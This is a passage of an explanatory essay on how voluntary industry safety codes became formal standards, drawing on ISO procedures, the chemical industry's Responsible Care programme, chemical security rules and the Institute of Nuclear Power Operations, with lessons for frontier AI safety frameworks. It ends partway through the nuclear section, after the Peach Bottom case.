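# Industry self-regulation that became formal standards, and what it implies for frontier AI

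## How a voluntary industry code becomes a formal standard

In industry self-regulation, firms write rules for their own conduct and follow them even though no law requires it. Early guilds of merchants and craftsmen set quality standards for their members' goods. In the last hundred years, chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators, electric utilities, securities dealers, payment card networks, laboratory scientists and makers of synthetic DNA have written rules on safety, security or honest dealing. Some of those rules stayed voluntary, but others became international standards, contract terms or law. The developers of the most capable AI systems have been writing safety rules since 2023, so what happened to the older codes now has practical importance for them and for governments.

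A voluntary code is a set of practices, usually written by a trade association, that firms adopt without a legal duty to do so. A consensus standard is a document that participants agree on through the open procedures of a recognised standards body. A regulatory standard is a requirement that a public authority can enforce. Codification means turning a voluntary code into a consensus standard, a regulatory standard or a binding condition of market access. One text can pass through several of these forms. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that most consensus standards are voluntary and become binding only if policymakers refer to them in regulation.

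### How a standards body reaches consensus

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, so companies have no vote. According to ISO, each national body chooses whether to join a technical committee as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observer, which can only follow the work and comment. Companies take part mainly through employees whom their national body nominates as experts.

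ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, share directives that set out the path to a standard (ISO/IEC, 2026). To start a project, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, and four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts. Those experts write a draft, which the committee circulates for comment and revises until its chair judges that the members have reached consensus. Every national body, whether or not it belongs to the committee, then has twelve weeks to vote. The text passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical reasons are not counted. If the text changes after this vote, a final six-week ballot usually follows, with the same thresholds.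 A project lapses if it has not reached that last stage within 36 months, unless the committee obtains an extension, which it can do once, for up to a year.

Consensus here means "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". It does not require unanimity. When there is a sustained objection, the committee's leaders decide whether it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may proceed if they fail, and the objector may appeal.

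### Six routes to codification

A standards body can adopt the code, and ISO and IEC have a procedure for adopting a document that another organisation has already published. A committee member, or an international association with liaison status, proposes the text with its owner's consent. The committee votes for four weeks on whether to start, and if two thirds are in favour, the text can go directly to a twelve-week vote of all national bodies. The two ballots take sixteen weeks in total, while the ordinary path can take up to three years. Nobody edits the text during this procedure, so it suits a code that other countries can accept as it stands. If comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends or the document starts again on the ordinary path. Where the market has an urgent need, a committee can also issue an outside document as a Publicly Available Specification,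 a lighter kind of publication that requires only a simple majority. The screening of orders for synthetic DNA is an industry practice that later entered an ISO standard.

A regulator can endorse a code or cite it in a rule. Federal and state regulators have incorporated many standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's trade association. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a 2016 circular from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, directs federal agencies to use consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of standards written only for government, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. An agency that chooses its own standard instead must report why. The preference covers only standards from a process with openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. A code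 that a trade association wrote by itself would normally fail the balance requirement, which is that no single interest dominates. Agencies may still consider such a code when no consensus standard would meet their needs, but an industry that wants its rules in regulation has good reason to take them through a standards body first.

A statute can make an industry body's rules binding on the whole industry, including firms that never agreed to them. The body then often becomes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. A government agency above it acts as a backstop, able to step in when self-regulation falls short. The US Congress authorised this arrangement for the electric grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, after which reliability rules that utilities had followed voluntarily became mandatory.

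Contracts can also make a code binding without any public authority. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require shops, through the banks that process their payments, to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The networks can enforce this because they control access to card payments, which shops need. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulatory organizations, describes membership, certification and market access as the means by which private bodies impose meaningful sanctions.

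A safe harbour is a gentler method that gives legal protection, or a presumption of compliance, to a firm that follows a named standard. Ohio, for instance, gives a company a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme conformed to a recognised framework. A company can still ignore the framework, but it then forgoes the defence.

Finally, a public funder can require grant recipients to follow a code. Institutions that take grants from the US National Institutes of Health for recombinant DNA research must follow the agency's biosafety guidelines, which grew out of precautions that scientists proposed for themselves. A private laboratory that takes no such funding may not have to follow the guidelines, even if its work is dangerous.

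### Why firms write codes and why others free-ride

Self-regulation costs money, and most industries do not adopt it. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations in the United States imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

The usual explanation is a shared reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares an industry's reputation to a fishery, because every firm draws on it and any firm can spoil it. The paper cites stock market studies as evidence. When one pharmaceutical firm recalled a drug, a portfolio of fifty rivals' shares fell by 1 per cent, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company issuing the recall. These studies do not isolate the cause. Investors may have thought less of the rivals' products or expected new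 rules for everyone. The argument is also weaker if outsiders can judge each firm separately, because a careful firm then has much less to fear from a careless one and less reason to police it.

Firms also regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a game in which firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a stricter law. If organising is very expensive, firms face no threat and do nothing. If it is very cheap, firms may also do nothing, because no cut they could afford would stop citizens from lobbying. Between these extremes, a voluntary cut can prevent the law. Under certain conditions, both sides are then better off because neither pays for a political fight, though the cut may still be smaller than would be best for society.

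Maxwell and his colleagues tested the idea on seventeen toxic chemicals at a time when no regulation limited their release. Total releases in the United States fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, and states with proportionally more members of conservation groups had lower releases. Membership is an indirect measure of the threat of law. The analysis accounts for the possibility that pollution drives people to join such groups, but conservation-minded states may also differ in other ways.

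Liability and insurance give firms a more private motive to join a code. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, observe that membership can work as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a firm can argue that it was following accepted practice and was not negligent. Insurers can strengthen this motive by charging less to firms that follow the code or refusing to cover those that don't.

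Only the private motives reward a firm for its own effort. When an industry improves its reputation or avoids a new law, every firm in it benefits, including those that did nothing. Suppose one firm in an industry of fifty spends $1 million on safety, and the industry's better reputation is worth $100,000 to each firm. The industry gains $5 million in benefits, but the firm that spent the money gets back only $100,000. Each firm therefore does better by not spending, whatever the others do. In general, if a firm's effort costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* firms, the industry gains whenever *nb* is greater than *c*, but the firm acting alone gains only if *b* is greater than *c*. A firm that benefits from a code's good reputation without paying to follow it is called a free rider.

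A very large firm may capture so much of the benefit that it contributes even if no other firm does. King and Lenox give the chemical company Du Pont as an example. Small groups also find it easier to cooperate than large ones. Apart from these effects of size, most codes have little to discourage free riding. Delmas and Keller (2005) reported more than 300 voluntary programmes in the European Union and more than 200 in the United States, most of them without explicit sanctions against free riders.

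Firms that join a code can also free-ride on it. If the association does not screen its members, the worst performers gain the most from joining, because membership hides their poor performance. Economists call this adverse selection. If the association does not check what members do afterwards, a firm can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts, which is moral hazard. King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike to the public, so outsiders may not know which firms to pressure.

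Some economists hold that a voluntary code will fail without explicit penalties. Others argue that embarrassment in front of fellow chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of useful techniques can change behaviour without them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began without outside checks, became a standard test of the two views. Industry associations have limited means to punish members, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may do to one another and an expelled firm still shares the industry's reputation. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, written for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King concludes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to enforce discipline, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

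Codification matters because an industry association can't bind firms that stay out. A statute can bind them, and a gatekeeper can make staying out too expensive. Without independent checks on what firms do, neither helps much against those that only pretend to comply.

### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. Some definitions also consider danger. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, for example, reserves the term for highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level requires. For example, a framework might require the company to protect a model against theft and misuse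 to a stated level before releasing it, if the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. These frameworks began as voluntary codes but, unusually, each company wrote its own. They are also hard to fit into a standards body's timetable, because developers can release several generations of models within the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for one standard.

### Five questions for each case

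The seven older industries differ in almost everything, so a fair comparison has to put the same questions to each.

1. What triggered the code? An industry that acts after a disaster may have more public pressure behind it than one that acts on a forecast.
2. Who checked compliance? The answer may be the firm itself, its trade association or someone independent of both. Only the last counts as third-party verification.
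3. What did non-compliance cost? A firm might face embarrassment, a fine, dearer insurance or the loss of its right to operate.
4. How was the code codified, if it was? More than one of the six routes may apply to the same code.
5. Did safety improve? This is the hardest to answer. Barnett and King warn against inferring what an institution achieved from the problem it might have been meant to solve. A sound answer needs measurements from before and after the code and, where possible, a comparison with firms that did not join.

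## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of conduct on health, safety, the environment and, since 2002, security. It began in Canada, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of it. Economists have been able to measure its effects unusually well because US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions and serious accidents.

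### From a one-page statement to a condition of membership

In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured public opinion at different distances from its plants. People within about six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the image of the whole industry. The company's president concluded that good conduct at its own plants hardly mattered. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the Responsible Care programme to this discovery. An accident at one nuclear power company can similarly damage public opinion of the others.

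The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a statement of policy in 1979. It was a page of good intentions, and no member had to sign it. About a dozen did so in 1983. When the association asked the rest, several refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use the statement as the test of due diligence after an accident. These firms saw that a code could hurt their defence in court as well as help it.

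In 1984, a poll showed wide public distrust of the industry, and a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. These events led the Canadian association to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership that year. The association also hoped to head off regulation, since the federal government was reviewing its law on environmental contaminants and the association's president was warning of "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions".

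Six task forces of company experts then turned the statement into working rules. They took their drafts to a panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, and each code went through six or seven drafts on average. The six finished codes had 152 elements and covered a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. Members had to audit themselves from 1993, and in 1994 the association added external verification by teams that included local residents.

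Even so, discipline in Canada was mild. By 1998 the association had asked one company to leave, for neglecting the required public outreach. A firm that broke environmental law did not automatically lose its certification, and in 1995 a member company, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under federal environmental legislation. Programme officials told Moffet and colleagues that keeping a violator damages the code's credibility, but expelling it means losing any influence over its later conduct.

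Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. The code was only partly responsible, because in the same years the government introduced mandatory emissions reporting, ran its own voluntary reduction programme and set legal targets for some substances. Public opinion of the industry also improved little, and in a 1999 survey people still rated it no better than fair at minimising risks to health and the environment.

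### The US codes and self-assessment

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1988. King and Lenox date the program from October 1989, when the members ratified it. The US version had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

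Those practices set requirements for a firm's actions but not for its results. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process, phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded itself once a year on a six-point scale, which ran from no action, through developing and carrying out plans, to reassessing practices already in place. The chief executive signed the result. One association publication said companies "move at the pace that's right for them", provided they reported continued progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none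 when King and Lenox wrote.

The code required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. To check compliance, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

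By then the association had introduced a form of peer review, in which people from other chemical companies examined a member's management systems. About 60 per cent of members took part, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study on lessons for AI standards. The reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations, and the association did not routinely publish their findings.

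### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox tested whether a code with no real penalties had changed what its members did. They used data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which larger US plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 did in 1996. The participants were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants.

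Simply adding up pounds of chemicals would have treated methanol like chlorine gas. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A plant's total is

*E* = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub>*e*<sub>c</sub>

where *e*<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that the plant released, and *w*<sub>c</sub> is one divided by the number of pounds at which federal law requires a report of an accidental spill. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with bigger plants counting for more.

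In 1990 the members were dirtier than expected for their size and line of business. Over the following years their scores improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox added a separate control for each firm, which in effect compares firms before and after they joined or left. That test was weak because few firms joined or left. King and Lenox therefore warn against saying that the code made members worse, but they found no evidence that it made them better.

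Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned the attention of campaigners and others towards firms outside it. If so, the code did some good that would count against it in a comparison of members with non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

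This study is usually cited as evidence that unverified codes attract free riders, though "attract" goes a little beyond the data. The association imposed the code on existing members, so the firms that were dirty in 1990 had not necessarily joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also did not see dirty firms rushing to join or clean ones leaving over the next six years. The study offers better evidence of another kind of free riding, in which firms belong to a code but do little to follow it. King and Lenox concluded that such a code probably needs explicit penalties administered by "informed outsiders."

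Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001. Their main concern was that firms choose whether to join. If firms that find pollution hard to cut are more likely to join, members' slow progress may reflect that difficulty rather than any effect of the programme. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size in some years, because plants reported them inconsistently on the federal form. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

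To separate the effect of Responsible Care membership from the effect of the kind of firm that joins, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed an instrumental variable, something that influences the decision to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. For a firm with several plants, they used the circumstances of its other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it already has to do part of the work, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaner techniques spread easily between a firm's plants, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for that.

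Their working paper covered 2,735 plants and found that, on average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to similar plants outside the programme. In a few of the analyses, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher. The article they published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while the average plant was cutting its own by about 4 per cent a year. The estimate changed a lot between the two versions, so its exact size deserves little weight, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. The working paper also found signs that firms with harder pollution problems had been more likely to join, which is closer to the adverse selection that King and Lenox could not clearly show.

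### What happened to accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite answer when they studied accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they combined the emissions register with federal records of workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their data covered 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms and 304 accidents from 1988 to 2001.

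In the raw data, members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with, in ways the data only partly showed. To account for this, the study used an instrument, this time the share of a firm's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm that had to cut those pollutants anyway could join Responsible Care at little extra cost and gain good publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the air rules had no direct effect on accidents, because the equipment they required, such as incinerators for waste gases, does not prevent falls or a dangerous build-up of pressure.

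With that correction, they estimated that members' plants had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants a year with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it, a reduction of 69 per cent. The estimated reduction was about 86 per cent for leaks, fires, explosions and other accidents involving matters the codes covered. The programme had no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents.

These figures are less precise than they look. The main result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the 5 per cent that most researchers use. It also depends on a hypothetical accident rate nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. When the two economists instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30 per cent when set against the members' actual rate. Matching, however,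 corrects only for differences that appear in the data. The finding that Responsible Care reduced accidents is more believable than the 69 per cent estimate.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care could have made plants safer without making them cleaner, because the two goals differ in their costs and benefits to a firm. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and a firm can often prevent accidents through closer attention from management. Responsible Care was good at directing that attention. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and executives from leading firms pressed laggards at regional meetings. Workers also had an obvious interest in cooperating. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment or a redesigned process. Several of the chemicals on the federal register were also unregulated, so a firm that stopped releasing them might earn nothing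 from it.

Much of the benefit of lower emissions goes to other people, so free riding is a bigger problem with emissions. This explanation fits both results, though neither study tested it directly. The difference is one of degree, because firms also gained something from running cleaner plants. Von Knebel notes that some insurers gave firms that carried out the code discounts of up to 30 per cent on environmental liability cover.

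### Certification and RC14001

By the end of the 1990s the programme was losing its purpose as well as its credibility. Von Knebel reports that laws and regulations required about 13 per cent of its contents when it began and about 75 per cent by 2000. Firms could hardly claim to be leading when they were mostly doing what the government required of everyone. King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's reform. When the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, covered the findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification.

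The association approved third-party certification in June 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to finish a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. A member that failed could now be removed from the association. Companies chose their own auditors, who looked at the company's headquarters and a sample of its sites, including at least eight sites if the company had more than 40.

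They could also choose between two certificates. One covers the association's own scheme, the Responsible Care Management System. The other, RC14001, combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. ISO 14001 sets out how an organisation should plan, monitor and correct its environmental work, but it contains no emission limits. RC14001 dates from 2000 and mainly suits firms that also need an ISO 14001 certificate, since one audit can cover both.

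A Canadian court case shows why linking Responsible Care to ISO was useful. In 1996 an Alberta court approved a settlement that required Prospec Chemicals to pay a $100,000 fine and obtain ISO 14001 certification by the middle of 1998. Prospec was applying to join the Canadian association at the time, so Responsible Care certification would have been an obvious alternative. The court order instead named ISO 14001, a consensus standard, even though Moffet and colleagues consider it less comprehensive than Responsible Care. RC14001 gave the industry's code some of that recognition, but Responsible Care itself did not become a consensus standard, because the industry still wrote the chemical-specific requirements.

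Certification should have fixed the problem that King and Lenox identified, and two studies have tested whether it did. Both compare the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants over the same period and found no discernible effect on emissions. Some accounts of Responsible Care rely on a 2013 draft of the emissions study, which reported that members cut pollution more after certification, but the published version did not support that finding.

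In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues also reran Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's older accident analysis on data from 1995 to 2010 and no longer found a benefit. Either the programme had helped mainly in its early years or the rest of the industry had caught up. If members were already taking every safety measure that paid for itself, an auditor could add little.

That doesn't explain the result for emissions, where there was plenty of room to improve. One likely reason is that auditors certified only that a company had a working management system, and a company can have one while setting itself modest targets. Letting firms pick their auditors probably didn't help. The studies could have missed a modest effect on serious accidents, which are rare, and their data stop five years after certification became compulsory. Still, they are the best available test of third-party verification in this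 industry, and they give no support to the idea that verification is enough by itself, since what the auditor has to verify also matters.

### Accident law with a separate origin

The federal rules on chemical accidents developed in parallel with Responsible Care rather than from it. Bhopal was an important stimulus for both. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. Congress added Section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act in 1990, which led to the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances.

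The law and the code resemble each other. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, discuss Section 112(r) and Responsible Care side by side. Responsible Care directs managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train staff and talk to the surrounding community, but it prescribes no particular technology or level of performance. Since both developed in the same period and dealt with the same danger, the resemblance is poor evidence that either produced the other. The legal rules also bound both members and non-members throughout the years that the accident studies cover, so those studies measure what the code added to the law, and nobody has measured what the code would have done alone.

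### The Security Code and the federal rules

The industry's code more plausibly shaped federal law on deliberate attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians and the press turned their attention to chemical plants as possible targets, and by 2002 the American Chemistry Council had added a Security Code to Responsible Care. A company first scored each site on how hard it would be to attack, how severe the consequences would be and how attractive it was as a target, and the total put the site in one of four tiers. Starting with its highest-risk sites, the company then assessed their security vulnerabilities and made improvements in proportion to the risk. An outsider, such as a firefighter, police officer, insurance auditor or government official, verified that the work was complete.

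By 2018, members had spent more than $17 billion on security under the code, according to a council representative's testimony to the Senate. Von Knebel adds that the code obtained a federal designation that acts as a safe harbour of sorts, protecting firms that follow the code from liability for losses in a terrorist attack.

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security set up the programme the following year. Like the Security Code, the rules sorted facilities into tiers by risk and required a vulnerability assessment, followed by a security plan with periodic audits. They differed in using federal inspectors instead of outside verifiers, and in drawing their list of chemicals largely from the Environmental Protection Agency's accident programme. The evidence that the Code influenced the rules is mostly their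 similarity, and sorting sites by risk is a common idea. But both used the same name for the vulnerability assessment and the same sequence of steps, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The government wrote its own rule on a similar pattern rather than adopting the industry's text, and extended it to high-risk facilities whose owners had never joined the association.

That rule is no longer in force. Congress had always put a time limit on the programme's authority, and let it expire on 28 July 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate failed on 26 July.

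Chemical Facility Security News (2023) reported that both the American Chemistry Council and the National Association of Chemical Distributors supported keeping the programme. The distributors complained that facilities would now have to face national security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023). Regulated firms often want rules to stay once they have paid to comply, because repeal helps competitors that have not. Here, chemical firms also lost a service that only the government could provide.

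That service was checking staff against the federal terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't access themselves. Without it, a company can put up fences and cameras but can't find out whether a new employee has known links to terrorism. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites, make them report their chemicals or hold them to their security plans, according to CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources*. It still offers voluntary advice through ChemLock. The Security Code still binds members of the American Chemistry Council, even though the federal rules have lapsed. Firms outside the association have no such obligation unless another body imposes one.

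The authority had still not been restored by September 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the situation. GAO's *Chemical Security* found that high-risk facilities were now responsible for managing their own security risks, and that 89 million people lived or worked near a facility with high-risk chemicals in 2025. CISA's chemical-sector staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025, so the agency was losing expertise as well as legal power. In May 2026 it was still exploring whether its remaining authority would let it offer companies voluntary watchlist checks. GAO recommended that the department provide a way to offer them.

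## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit body in Atlanta that inspects and rates every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. The companies that run the plants set it up in 1979 and still pay for it. Like the chemical industry's association, it has no legal power over its members. But it sends its own inspectors instead of letting members grade themselves, and a bad enough report can help end an executive's career. After the BP oil spill of 2010, nuclear executives offered INPO as a model for the oil industry. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation for advice to AI developers.

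### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a minor fault occurred at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Two weeks later President Carter appointed a commission of twelve to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called the commission one of the most diverse groups he had ever worked with.

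The commission concluded that poor training had added significantly to the danger at nuclear plants. It also thought that obeying the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

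Four industry groups announced plans for a national institute on 28 June, months before the commission reported, according to an NRC memorandum by Mattson (1979), *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*. INPO opened that December, although WANO's *Our History* describes it as a response to the commission. The companies expected tougher regulation, and their chief executives thought they could deal with it better together than separately, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

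### Hostages of each other

The best-known explanation of why the companies accepted an inspector is in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. After Three Mile Island, every operator could see that a serious accident at any plant might turn the public and Congress against all of them. A company with excellent plants therefore depended on the worst-run company in the country. In the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO likewise explained that it exists because any one utility's actions affect all the others. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which pressure comes mainly from peers who share a sense of how a responsible operator behaves.

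Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but for years their code achieved little. Nuclear operators had the advantage of being only a few dozen companies with similar technology, and most were regional monopolies that lost nothing by teaching each other. One regulator could also impose costs on all of them at once.

Even so, the free-rider problem remained. A shared fate gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but much less reason to spend money on its own plants. Rees's argument explains why the companies wanted an inspector, but INPO still had to find ways to make a reluctant member act.

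### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO's work begins with written standards, the Performance Objectives and Criteria, which now cover 15 areas of a plant's operations. They are meant to exceed the legal minimum, and they state what a plant should achieve but not how. Members help write them, but INPO makes the final decisions, according to slides presented at CSIS, a Washington research institute.

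A team then visits the plant and compares what it sees with the standards. Visits were about 17 months apart in 1991, according to GAO, and are now about two years apart. INPO has only about 305 permanent employees, so it relies heavily on people from other plants. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, says INPO expected its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A visiting supervisor knows from daily work where operators are tempted to take shortcuts, and can bring back to their own plant anything the host plant does better.

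The team writes up each shortfall as an "area for improvement" and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. INPO also gives the plant a single overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Since 2014 it has also monitored performance data between visits. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that just under 70 per cent of stations now need only the lowest level of attention. INPO wants 90 per cent by 2030.

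The next source of pressure is embarrassment. INPO holds an annual conference for chief executives, with a closed session in which the head of a badly rated plant faces colleagues who know the rating. Nobody outside the industry sees the ratings, but a chief executive is likely to value these colleagues' opinions. Michael Morris, then head of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and INPO emerged stronger only after senior executives reviewed the dispute and backed it.

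Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, so the utilities that buy its policies also own it and share its losses. It covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of buying replacement electricity while the plant is out of service. Members have authorised INPO to send NEIL its evaluations, and the CSIS slides list effects on premiums and coverage. Former INPO president James Ellis counted insurance rates among the reasons INPO works.

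This addresses the free-rider problem because a careless company itself pays more. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favors a mutual insurer for AI developers. But NEIL covers owners' own losses, and in 1991 the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive INPO's reports.

If a member still does not respond, INPO's president goes to the member's chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the company's membership, which would leave the company with no new evaluations to show its insurer.

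Only the NRC can legally close a plant. Its resident inspectors read INPO's evaluations but, under procedures dating from August 1990, may not take the reports away or base regulatory action on them. Operators must tell the NRC about any significant safety problem that INPO finds. The two systems were less separate in the early 1980s. The NRC sent special teams to examine management at ten plants in 1981, but in 1982 it cut the number to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

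### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in the 1980s. The plant's troubles show the whole sequence in unusual detail because the NRC's files include a confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the agency.

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. Its team told the chief executive about weak supervision and a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers to confront poor work. INPO returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. When the company's managers became defensive, Pate wrote to the chief executive and then met him privately in April 1986. The NRC was also applying pressure. That June, according to a later NRC document, it imposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors. Its chairman met the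 chief executive in November. By then INPO had inspected again, seen some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

Five months later the NRC learned from six General Electric engineers that operators were sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional, and they had complained to management without success. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered the plant to shut down because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). In the company's own investigation, witnesses described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

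INPO had been right about the managers for more than two years, but it had neither changed them nor discovered the sleeping operators.

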